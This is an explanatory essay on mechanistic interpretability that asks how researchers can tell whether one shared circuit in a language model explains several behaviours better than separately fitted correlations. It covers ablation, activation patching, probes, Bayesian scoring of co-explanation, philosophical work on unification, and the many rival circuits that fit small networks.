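# Testing whether one shared circuit explains a neural network better than fitted correlations

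## What a shared circuit claims and what fitted correlations claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's numerical weights automatically, and nobody writes down the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to work it out by examining and altering its internal parts. Most of this work concerns language models, which are networks that read a text and assign a probability to every possible next word. Researchers usually end up with a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think produces some behaviour.

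A model that repeats a name, finishes a repeated list and picks the right person in a sentence about a gift may use one copying circuit for all three, or it may use three unrelated mechanisms. A researcher could match the same outputs with three separately fitted statistical predictors, without claiming a common cause. Outputs alone rarely show whether the model uses a shared circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input-output behaviour can run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

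### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer has two kinds of component that read from the stream and write back to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

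$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have written to it. Unrolling the formula shows that the final stream is the input vector plus the sum of everything that every component wrote. A last step converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

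Because contributions add up, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the network run. What an attention head does is also fairly easy to understand. At each position, it compares a "query" with the "keys" of that position and the earlier ones, and it copies more from positions whose keys match better. A head can therefore copy the name "Mary" from the start of a sentence to its end.

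A neural network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the routes from one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, though some researchers work with single neurons or learned features. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of finding a circuit. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric for it, and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they remove connections one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the metric. Each circuit is therefore specific to a behaviour as the chosen prompts define it.

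The best-known case involves sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes them. They proposed a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In their circuit, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

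### Four experiments on one sentence

Suppose a researcher suspects that one late attention head, call it H, copies "Mary" to the end of that sentence.

**Ablation** removes H's contribution by replacing its output with another value. If H matters, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" should shrink. The choice of replacement affects the result. Later components may rely on H's average output, which is lost if the replacement is zero, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero. They instead used H's average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which preserves the fact that H outputs some name but erases which name it is. Another option is H's output on a single different input.

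Researchers can test a proposed circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely it still reproduces the full model's behaviour. This closeness is called faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires each step of the explanation to match what the model does internally. A circuit can be behaviourally faithful even when the researcher's explanation of its parts is wrong.

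A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying the name when the main copying heads are disabled. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An ablated head therefore looks less important than it is, though its effect usually remains visible.

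**Activation patching** is more selective because it can show which fact H carries about the sentence. The researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John", and saves H's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, replacing H's output with the saved one. If the logits shift towards "John", H carries information that differs between the two sentences.

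The choice of second sentence determines what differs between the two. Changing the final name, as above, changes the answer and moves it from first position to second. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer to "John" but leaves it in first position. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps "Mary" as the answer but moves it to second position. A component that tracked only whether a person's name comes next would show no effect in any of these comparisons.

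The result also depends on the direction of patching. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, pasting a good value for one of them into a bad run restores nothing, but pasting a bad value for either into a good run breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough alone, one good value restores the behaviour and one bad value doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat pasting good values into a bad run as evidence about sufficiency, and pasting bad values into a good run as evidence about necessity.

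An **interchange intervention** is activation patching in which the researcher predicts the result from an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, says where in the network each variable sits, and works out what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from another input. For example, the variable could be the place of the name to output. In the original sentence its value is "first". In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" its value is "second", and the answer is again "Mary". With the value from this sentence copied into the original, the algorithm should output the original's second name, "John", which neither sentence produces on its own. Patching a component that stored only the word "Mary" would leave the output unchanged, so the test can distinguish a component that stores the name's place from one that stores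 the name itself.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal treatment, which uses an alignment to match groups of variables in the network to the variables of the algorithm. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small, swapping the place variable along a single learned direction. The output matched the prediction in about 70 per cent of swaps when they intervened on the residual stream at the best layer, but in only about 4 per cent when they intervened inside the MLP block. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses two variables, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Its test sentences invert the names, the positions or both, and the results give some evidence that the two variables are separable inside the network.

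A **probe** involves no intervention. The researcher runs thousands of such sentences, records the activation $h$ at the last position, labels each sentence by whether the answer stood first or second, and fits a small classifier $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. High accuracy on fresh sentences shows that the classifier can recover the answer's position from $h$, but not that the model uses this information, since later layers may not use it. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks involving that concept. A probe can become part of a causal test if the researcher then erases or swaps the direction it found and measures the effect on the output.

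### One data set, two accounts

An invented example shows where the rival accounts part. Take 100 first names and put each into three prompts, so that the right answer is the same name every time. For "Mary" the prompts are:

- a gift sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- a repeated phrase: "Aunt Mary sat down. Later, Aunt"
- a repeated list: "Guests: Paul, Anna, Mary. Again: Paul, Anna,"

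Suppose the model gives the right name on 90 of the 100 prompts of each kind. The shared-circuit explanation is that other components select a name and head H copies it to the end. The correlational account is three fitted regressions, one for each kind of prompt. Each regression scores the names in the text by surface features, such as how often a name occurs and which word precedes it, and picks the name with the highest score. Both accounts predict the right name on every prompt, so both match the model on 270 of the 300 prompts.

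| New observation | Copying circuit | Three regressions | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts of the same three kinds | Right name | Right name | No |
| A probe reads the right name from H's activations | Expected | Compatible | No |
| Ablating H | All three behaviours get worse | No change, as the text is the same | Yes, with a caveat |
| Pasting H's output from the "Mary" list into a gift sentence about "Susan" | Answer becomes "Mary" | Answer stays "Susan" | Yes |
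| A fourth task that needs copying | Model uses H for it | No forecast without a fourth regression | Yes |
| The ten failures fall on the same ten names in all three tasks | Expected if H handles those names badly | A coincidence | Partly |

Ablation gives limited evidence of a shared circuit, because some parts of a network are necessary for almost everything. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on the gift sentences when they knocked out any single MLP block except the one in the first layer. If all three behaviours depended on a block like that, ablating it would impair all three even if they had nothing else in common. Pasting H's output from one task into another gives stronger evidence, because the copying account predicts which wrong answer should appear.

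Failures that coincide across the three tasks are good evidence of some common cause but only weak evidence that the cause is H. If failures in the three tasks were independent, we would expect $100 \times 0.1^3 = 0.1$ names to fail in all three, so ten such names would be very surprising. But a regression that included the rarity of a name among its features could forecast the same ten failures. And a rare name that the model splits into several tokens might disrupt three separate mechanisms.

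The fourth task is informative whether or not H is involved, though not equally in both cases. If the model performs the task without using H, the copying explanation may still be true of the original three behaviours, but it applies more narrowly, so there is less reason to prefer it to separate fits.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The three regressions explain the model in an old sense of "explain". On the statistical-relevance view, X explains Y if and only if $P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$, that is, if knowing X changes the probability of Y. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the example of explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. Temperature is a plausible cause of sales, but the criterion doesn't require a cause. Shark attacks, their other example, also predict ice cream sales, presumably because hot weather and crowded beaches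 contribute to both. An intervention would distinguish this correlation from a causal effect, since preventing shark attacks should not reduce ice cream sales.

Their own definition of a valid mechanistic explanation has four conditions, and the copying example shows what each requires.

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network itself, and leaves aside the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools. Head H belongs to the network.
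- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities in the model. H and its outputs are there to inspect, whereas a notional "tendency to repeat" might only be a convenient summary.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to behaviour. "H copies the name" is one link, and a full explanation would also cover how the model selects the name.
- **Falsifiable.** It yields predictions that could fail, such as the switch from "Susan" to "Mary".

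The regressions are falsifiable, since results on new prompts could contradict them. But they fail the causal-mechanistic condition, because a correlation between a surface feature and the output doesn't describe any of the steps between them.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Whether an explanation is causal depends on what it claims about interventions, and the way to test those claims is to intervene. Unity is a separate property, though contrasting a "shared circuit" with "fitted correlations" can suggest that a causal explanation must also be unified. A single regression fitted to all 300 prompts would be completely unified but no more causal than the three regressions it replaced.

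A model may actually use many rules rather than one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or use bags of faulty heuristics, and researchers have described arithmetic in language models in similar terms. The true causal explanation of such a model is a long list of small rules, and a single elegant mechanism would be a false explanation. In the extreme case, the explanation is the complete record of every calculation the network performs on each input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this record as valid on all four conditions but think it a poor explanation, since it compresses nothing and treats every input independently.

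Shared components do not guarantee a shared algorithm. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After "A B" and a later "A", they make "B" a more likely prediction. Wang and colleagues found such heads in the circuit for the gift sentence, where their output signals that "John" is a repeat and points to where the name first appeared. Ablating these heads could harm both tasks, even though they contribute something different to each. Different components can also do the same job. In the same circuit, duplicate-token heads flag the repeated name by a more direct route. An overlap in components is therefore a reason to run an interchange intervention across the two tasks, but it cannot replace one.

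Researchers mostly assess circuits one at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that explanations of two related tasks typically get no extra credit for sharing parts, and propose scoring co-explanation, the part of an explanation's success that comes from predicting observations jointly.

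## How theory scores one mechanism against many separate fits

The idea of scoring co-explanation comes from cognitive science. Experiments show that people value many qualities in an explanation, such as simplicity and breadth, whereas Bayesian theory has a single measure, the probability that the explanation is true given the evidence. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) argued that these qualities are terms in calculating that probability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied these terms to explanations of neural networks.

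In this framework, an explanation $E$ is anything that assigns probabilities to possible observations. A circuit and a set of regressions can both do this, so one formula can score them.

### Splitting the likelihood

Suppose a researcher has observations $\mathbf{x} = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$. The accuracy of $E$ is the probability it gives to all of them together, $\mathrm{Acc}(E) = P(\mathbf{x} \mid E)$. The logarithm of accuracy, called the log-likelihood, splits into two parts:

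$$\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid E) = \underbrace{\sum_{i} \log P(x_i\mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(\mathbf{x}\mid E)}{\prod_{i} P(x_i\mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}$$

Descriptiveness is the sum of the log-probabilities that $E$ assigns to each observation alone. Co-explanation is the log of the ratio between the joint probability of the observations under $E$ and the product of their individual probabilities. It is zero if $E$ treats the observations as independent, and positive if $E$ makes the observed combination more likely than independence would. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of $E$ given the data is the sum of descriptiveness, co-explanation and the log of $E$'s prior probability, which accounts for simplicity, plus a constant that is the same for every explanation.

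Each part has a counterpart that a researcher can work out before seeing any data:

$$\mathrm{Power}(E) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log P(x_i\mid E)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\mathbf{x}\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}\right]$$

Power is expected descriptiveness, and unification is expected co-explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo take the average over the data that $E$ predicts, so unification measures how strongly the observations would be linked if $E$ were true. An explanation that predicts strong links where none exist is therefore highly unifying, but its co-explanation will be poor because co-explanation depends on whether the actual data contain those links.

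### Two behaviours on 20 inputs

In an invented example, a researcher tests a model on 20 inputs and records whether each of two behaviours succeeds. Both succeed on the same ten inputs and fail on the other ten.

One account fits a separate success rate to each of the two behaviours. Both rates are 1/2, so each of the 40 outcomes has probability 1/2 and the log-likelihood is −40 bits. The account treats the behaviours as independent, so its co-explanation is zero.

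Under the rival account, a shared cause is on for half the inputs, and both behaviours succeed when it is on and fail when it is off. Each individual outcome still has probability 1/2, so descriptiveness is again −40 bits. But the pair of outcomes on each input now has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence. The gain is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit per input, or 20 bits in total, which makes the data about a million times more probable than under the separate rates.

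In real data, the behaviours rarely agree on every input. If they agreed on only 18 of the 20, the strict shared cause would be refuted, since it gave disagreement a probability of zero. A looser version that expects agreement 90 per cent of the time gains 0.85 bits for each agreement and loses 2.32 bits for each disagreement, for a total of 10.6 bits. That is just over half the 20 bits the strict version would score if the behaviours agreed on all 20 inputs.

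### Letting the correlations be joint

The comparison so far is unfair to the correlational approach, because a statistician can also fit the behaviours jointly. A table with a fitted probability for each of the four combinations (both succeed, only the first, only the second, neither) matches the data perfectly and gets the same 20 bits as the shared cause, but it needs more free parameters.

The Bayesian Information Criterion, one of several ways to penalise parameters, subtracts $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each parameter, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that is about 2.2 bits per parameter.

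| Account | Free parameters | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate rates | 2 | −40 | 0 | −4.3 | −44.3 |
| Full joint table | 3 | −40 | 20 | −6.5 | −26.5 |
| A cause that settles both outcomes | 1 | −40 | 20 | −2.2 | −22.2 |
| A cause that only shifts the odds of each | 5 | −40 | 20 | −10.8 | −30.8 |

The last row is a general model of a common cause, which the philosopher of science Wayne Myrvold sets out in *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016). One parameter gives how often the cause is on, and each effect has two more, for its probability when the cause is on and when it is off. With only two behaviours, this model needs more parameters than the full table. Two behaviours are therefore too few for the penalty to favour a hidden cause over a joint fit, unless the researcher has independent grounds for the strict version.

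The table has fewer parameters than the hidden cause for two behaviours, but more for four or more. For $k$ behaviours, the table has $2^k - 1$ parameters and the hidden cause has $2k + 1$, so both have seven at three behaviours. At five, the table has 31 and the hidden cause has 11. With 100 inputs, the table's 20 extra parameters require $\tfrac{20}{2}\log_2 100 \approx 66$ bits.

The table can match any pattern the hidden cause can, so it always fits at least as well. The comparison therefore depends on whether it fits more than 66 bits better. If a single on-off cause produced the data, the spare parameters would fit only noise, and in large samples they would improve the fit by about 14 bits on average. An improvement well beyond 66 bits would suggest that the behaviours depend on each other in ways one such cause can't produce. The penalty is approximate because it assumes that each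 parameter changes the predictions in its own way. This assumption fails for the five-parameter row above, where many different settings give the same four probabilities.

### A hidden factor fitted to outputs scores the same

A statistician can also fit the 11-parameter model without looking inside the network, using only five columns of successes and failures and a standard method for estimating a hidden variable. If this model and the circuit explanation imply the same joint distribution, they have the same likelihood, co-explanation and number of parameters. The circuit researcher thinks the hidden variable is the state of a particular attention head. But co-explanation alone can't establish causation, because the score doesn't rule out other variables, such as the rarity of a name or the length of the prompt.

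Interventions can distinguish the two, as in the copying example, because the statistician's model has no head to ablate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their causal-mechanistic condition before comparing explanations on co-explanation, and that condition rules out the statistician's model.

How the score divides between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how the observations are worded. Suppose the researcher records "the second behaviour did the same as the first" instead of "the second behaviour succeeded". The strict shared cause predicts this new observation with certainty, so its descriptiveness rises to −20 bits and its co-explanation falls to zero, though the information in the data is unchanged. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge this effect with a medical example, in which doctors who worked with temperature minus blood oxygen would find a diagnosis less co-explanatory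 and more descriptive. The sum of the two terms stays the same, so it is the safer basis for comparing explanations. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* argues more generally that if unification is a reason for belief, logically equivalent bodies of evidence should be equally unified, and that the leading Bayesian accounts break this rule.

Learning more about the mechanism can also lower co-explanation. If the researcher could read the state of the shared cause on each input, they could predict both outcomes with certainty, and neither outcome would give further information about the other. Descriptiveness would rise from −40 to zero, and co-explanation would fall from 20 to zero. A low score may therefore mean that an explanation doesn't connect the outcomes, or that it already determines them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's extreme case, the complete record of a network's calculations, scores zero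 on co-explanation even though it accounts for every output.

### Three measures of simplicity

Counting parameters is one way to measure **parsimony**, the number of things an explanation posits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two other measures. **Conciseness** is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone who already knows the background theory. **Kolmogorov complexity** is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

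These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony counts an attention head and an MLP block with thousands of neurons as one component each, so a circuit made of one MLP block looks simpler than a circuit of three neurons. Description length avoids this problem but depends on the audience, because a specialist understands the phrase "induction head" while other readers need a paragraph of explanation. Kolmogorov complexity reflects any pattern. If the 31 numbers in the joint table all follow from the 11 numbers of a hidden cause, a short program can compute them, and the table is then almost as simple as the cause. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can only set an upper limit on it by writing a program.

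The choice has had practical effects for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually measure their simplicity by counting the features active at once, which is a parsimony count. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others switched to description length. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this avoided unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the resulting explanation unique.

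Description length also favors explanations with shared parts, which co-explanation may not. Suppose it takes 200 bits to specify what one copying head does. If three tasks all use this head, explaining them together takes those 200 bits only once, while three explanations that each use a separate mechanism of equal complexity take 600 bits in total.

### Hard-to-vary explanations

A researcher can rescue almost any explanation by adding exceptions. The physicist David Deutsch therefore asks for explanations that are hard to vary, such as the modern explanation of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace the characters and their motives and still predict one winter a year. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. It needs all of its details to account for the seasons, and it also implies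 that they are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ is a measure of complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the balance of fit and simplicity.

In the 20-input example, the looser shared cause gives agreement a probability of 90 per cent. Suppose input 7 is one of the two disagreements, and we add the exception "except on input 7, where the behaviours usually differ". This raises the probability of the outcome on that input from 0.05 to 0.45, a gain of 3.2 bits. But it takes about 4.3 bits to single out one input among 20, so the exception makes the explanation worse. Now suppose there are 400 inputs, and 20 disagreements all involve names that the model splits into several tokens. An exception for such names would gain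 about 63 bits and take only one short clause to state, so it would improve the explanation.

The criterion compares an explanation only with its near neighbours. A shared circuit and a set of regressions could each be at a local maximum, and the criterion would then not help a researcher choose between them. The formula also uses the data that the explanation was built to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say informally that a patched explanation should do worse on new data, but the formula uses a complexity penalty instead of new data.

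### How circuit research rates

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these measures with others from the philosophy of science in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. In their framework, a virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They take internal consistency and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn, and the appeal to general laws from Carl Hempel. Fruitfulness is success on data that were not available when the explanation was made. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for deciding between explanations.

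They then rate four methods, including clustering, sparse autoencoders and compact proofs. Clustering, which groups similar inputs and represents each group by a typical member, fails because it gives no causal account. Sparse autoencoders get some credit for co-explanation because one dictionary must represent all the activations at a given layer. Compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the model, rate well because they measure both accuracy and simplicity directly.

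Circuit research scores well on falsifiability and on matching the network under interventions, but poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws. One reason for the low scores is that a circuit can pass the standard tests without anyone comparing it with the circuit for another task. Those tests check whether a circuit is faithful, complete (it and the full model behave alike when the same parts are removed from both) and minimal (it has no unnecessary parts). Ayonrinde and Jaburi do mention one co-explaining mechanism, the induction head, which models reuse for many tasks.

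These ratings are judgements, on a three-level scale, of what each method rewards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi did not calculate co-explanation for any circuit, so the ratings are evidence about researchers' habits but provide little evidence about whether networks share mechanisms. Their complaint also covers two separate omissions, which are a shorter description of the model and a prediction of which inputs make several behaviours fail together. A catalogue of heads that recur across tasks would supply only the first, while the hidden-factor model supplies only the second.

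High co-explanation isn't always a good sign, either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that conspiracy theories are often abnormally good at both empirical terms, because they account for odd facts that the official story makes unlikely and link seemingly unrelated events through hidden causes. They usually do badly on simplicity, since each piece of contrary evidence requires another plotter or a wider cover-up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat the warning for interpretability. A claim about a shared circuit could fail in the same way. Backup heads are real, but a researcher who blamed an undetected backup every time an ablation failed to have the predicted effect would be adding a hidden cause for each failure. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, so the remedy is to weigh co-explanation against complexity and background knowledge rather than distrust it altogether.

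### Is unification evidence?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether unification is a reason to believe a theory or only makes it more appealing. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept, and that this reduction is the essence of scientific explanation. His example is the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, scientists had to accept as separate facts that gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, obey Graham's law of diffusion, and have certain heat capacities. All three follow if molecules obey the laws of mechanics, so scientists only have to accept that one fact.

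Counting laws is difficult because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replied that the joined statement still breaks into parts that scientists could accept on separate grounds, so joining the laws does not reduce their number. He admitted that he had little illuminating to say about what makes grounds separate. From 1981, Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. On his account, a theory unifies if it derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. On either view, presenting three regressions together does not unify them.

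Neither proposal shows that a unified theory is more likely to be right. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, gave a statistical reason for preferring one. They used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data by taking its natural log-likelihood and subtracting one for each adjustable parameter. The result lets data help settle what form of curve to fit, which many had thought only simplicity or prior belief could decide. A model with many parameters fits some of the noise in its data, and this makes its predictions worse because new data will have different noise. A unified model has fewer parameters, so it fits less of the noise.

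For the five behaviours above, Akaike's penalty on the 20 extra parameters is about 29 bits, while the Bayesian criterion's is 66. A joint table that fitted 40 bits better would therefore win only under Akaike's criterion. Predicting accurately is also a different goal from finding the mechanism. When data are scarce, a model that is too simple can predict better than the true one, because the true one has too many parameters to estimate reliably. If a network used 30 small rules, a single-cause model fitted to 100 inputs might predict its behaviour better than a model with all 30.

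Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) argues that unification is evidence in its own right. It compares the astronomy of Ptolemy and Copernicus. Mars and Jupiter appear to move backwards across the sky only when they are near the point opposite the Sun. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, each planet has its own small circle, or epicycle, and the geometry does not require its motion on that circle to be coordinated with the Sun's. In the Copernican system, a planet appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it, so the orbital periods fix the timing, and one set of observations becomes informative about another.

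Myrvold showed that this contributes to the support for a hypothesis $h$. Write $I(\mathbf{x})$ for how much the observations tell us about one another on background knowledge alone, and $I(\mathbf{x} \mid h)$ for how much they do so if $h$ is true, which is the same quantity as co-explanation. Then

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid \mathbf{x})}{P(h)} = \sum_i \log\frac{P(h\mid x_i)}{P(h)} + \big[I(\mathbf{x}\mid h) - I(\mathbf{x})\big].$$

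The last term is the extra support from unification, and it requires no prior belief that nature is simple. In *Discussion*, Forster agreed that Myrvold had captured something important about unified theories, but thought predictive accuracy better explained why unification is valuable.

Marc Lange raised a sharper objection, that a hypothesis of sheer coincidence gets the same extra support. Myrvold's later paper illustrates the problem with two reports of ten coin flips that match exactly. One hypothesis is that both reports describe the same ten flips of a fair coin. Another is that they describe separate flips of two fair coins that happened to agree. Both hypotheses make the match certain, so each gains a factor of 1,024 over the plain hypothesis of two separate fair coins, which doesn't assume that the flips agree. Myrvold answers that the coincidence hypothesis started out 1,024 times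 less probable than the plain one, so the gain only makes the two equally probable. In his view, a common origin adds no support beyond what comes from the information that the observations give about each other.

He applies the same reasoning to a patient with two symptoms. One disease might cause both, or two diseases might cause one each. If the symptoms are equally likely either way, they support both diagnoses equally, and the choice depends on whether the single disease is more common than the combination. Similarly, if one shared circuit and two separate ones predict the same data, the choice depends on how often networks of that kind reuse a mechanism, which researchers would have to find out by studying many networks.

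Thomas Blanchard thinks a genuine common-origin explanation deserves a higher prior than a bare coincidence, as Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid recount in *Unification and Surprise*. They go further and argue that the discovery of a unified theory can itself be evidence. If scientists don't expect any single theory to cover their data from very different domains, but then find one, the best explanation may be that the correct theory is unified. If they can find no other unified theory, they should become more confident in the one they have. But their surprise must be well founded, because someone who doesn't know how easy it is to build unified theories in a field will be impressed by one for no good reason. By that standard, a large overlap between the circuits for two tasks is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the same search rarely finds as much overlap between unrelated tasks.

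## When the evidence admits several explanations

A unified explanation gains support when scientists look for competing explanations and find none. That search is hard to do in a large neural network because nobody can list every possible circuit. In very small networks, researchers can list them all, and they usually find many that pass the same tests.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data. Suppose a model treats each measurement as the sum of two unknown numbers plus noise. If the measurements average 10, then 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. More measurements of the sum won't show which pair is right, but measuring one of the numbers separately would. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have set.

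Two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions or describe the network at different levels of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore look for incompatible explanations, which cover the same behaviour and meet the same criteria but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

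### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Y always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

A researcher looking for the circuit has four candidates: {A}, {B}, {A, B}, and the empty circuit. To test {A}, the researcher sets B to 0 and runs the network. The output then equals A, which equals X, so {A} is perfectly faithful. {B} is perfectly faithful for the same reason, and {A, B} is too, because testing it leaves the network unchanged. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

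Minimality rules out {A, B} because either component is unnecessary when the other is present, yet {A, B} is the only candidate that describes the whole mechanism. Minimality also gives no basis for choosing between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that treats the two components alike must give both circuits the same score.

Interventions on single components are better at distinguishing between the candidate explanations. Each candidate implies a particular output when a researcher fixes component A or B at some value, assuming components outside the circuit have no effect.

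| Intervention | Network's output | {A} implies | {B} implies | {A, B} implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value A takes on the other input. This intervention refutes {B}, which implies that the output stays at 0. A researcher who only set components to 0, one at a time, would see no change in either case and might conclude that neither component matters.

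Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly. In this example we know in advance which tests to add, but in a large network a second pathway may be active only on some inputs, and the hard part is finding the intervention that reveals it.

The paper calls this situation overdetermination, because the network itself contains more than one sufficient cause. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many different predictors fit the same observations. Underspecification mainly affects probes and other fitted predictors, and restricting the kinds of predictor allowed helps with it. Overdetermination calls for more informative interventions.

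Overdetermination can also make a comparison between tasks misleading. Suppose a second behaviour in the same network also depends on "A or B". A search might return {A} for the first behaviour and {B} for the second. Both circuits would be perfectly faithful, but they would share no components even though both behaviours use the same mechanism.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so its circuits consist of single neurons and the connections between them. They used it to test two strategies that researchers apply to larger models.

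One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron can have several interpretations because a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In another network of the same size, one neuron computes "not both inputs" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither input" if it is 0.321. The neuron's activation evidently depends on how many inputs are 1, so a researcher could also describe it as a counter. Some of the ambiguity comes from reducing a graded activation to two values.

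The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. An algorithm for XOR might compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition holds. The researcher looks for neurons that hold these intermediate values and checks each placement with interchange interventions. In their main example, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

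Some of these conflicts are superficial. The search for circuits included the whole network, so some of the 85 circuits contain others. Four algorithms fitted the network with the ambiguous neuron, but two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. Most people would call them the same algorithm. Other conflicts are harder to dismiss. In that network, either of two neurons could hold the value of "at least one", much as A and B could each account for Y.

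The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 for the circuit-first strategy and 8 for the algorithm-first strategy. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because in this experiment Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

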